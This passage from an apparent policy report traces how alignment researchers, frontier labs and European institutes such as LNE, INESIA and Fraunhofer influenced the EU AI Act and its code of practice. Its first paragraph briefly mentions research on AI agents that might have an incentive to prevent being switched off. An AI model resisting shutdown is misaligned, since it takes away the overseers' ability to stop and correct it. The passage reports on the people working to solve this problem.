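A few people have moved in the other direction. Koen Holtman, a Dutch systems researcher, has written papers on designing an AI agent that does not resist being switched off, and has contributed to JTC 21. This problem is similar to the blade's stopping function, except that an AI agent might have an incentive to prevent the stop. With colleagues at the AI Standards Lab, he also compiled a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for writers of general-purpose AI standards. Nicolas Moës, now vice-chair of the scientific panel, represented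 Belgium in JTC 21 while at The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigned for stricter duties on the most capable models. JTC 21's confidentiality rules make their proposals as hard to trace as a Fraunhofer engineer's.

The clearest institutional link is in France. LNE is one of four bodies in INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which opened on 31 January 2025. The others are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation. LNE (2025) describes three tasks, which are evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, making advanced models secure, and supporting regulation. The government's defence and security secretariat and the directorate for enterprise lead INESIA together. Through INESIA, France joined an international network of AI safety institutes, which tested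 language models together in 2025.

LNE has long experience of measuring language and image systems and, by its own count, had done more than 1,500 AI evaluations by February 2025. Its announcement does not name a frontier model it has tested or a method it has contributed. LNE's role in INESIA is therefore good evidence that a government considers a metrology laboratory useful for work on advanced models, but not yet that LNE has changed how anyone evaluates them. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and it could give LNE a more direct role by choosing it for an evaluation.

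Some institutes also develop general-purpose models. Fraunhofer led the project that produced Teuken-7B, a language model for the EU's official languages, and TNO leads a Dutch project called GPT-NL. Teuken has seven billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about four trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a sixtieth of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Building such models gives the institutes direct knowledge of training, but not of the dangerous capabilities that the code's safety chapter addresses.

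### Routes into the rules

The evidence is stronger for the alignment groups than for the institutes partly because more of it is public. The Commission publishes the panel members' biographies and declarations of interest, while nobody publishes who employs JTC 21's experts. An institute could have had as much effect on a standard as Bengio had on the code without leaving a comparable record.

| Community | Main route | Documented effect on the text | Strength of evidence |
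|---|---|---|---|
| US frontier labs | Meetings, white papers, their own safety frameworks | Parliament dropped an amendment OpenAI opposed; the code uses capability tiers | Moderate for the Act, strong for the code |
| European model developers | National governments | Details left to a code; lighter duties for some open-source models | Moderate, since others wanted the same |
| Alignment researchers and allied non-profits | Open letters, the Bletchley summit, chairs of the code | Recital 110 on control; the code's terms on loss of control and safety guarantees | Moderate for the Act, strong for the code |
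| Applied institutes | National roadmaps, standards committees, INESIA | The founding of JTC 21 drew on the German roadmap; no distinctive match known in the model chapter or the code | Strong for involvement, weak for wording |
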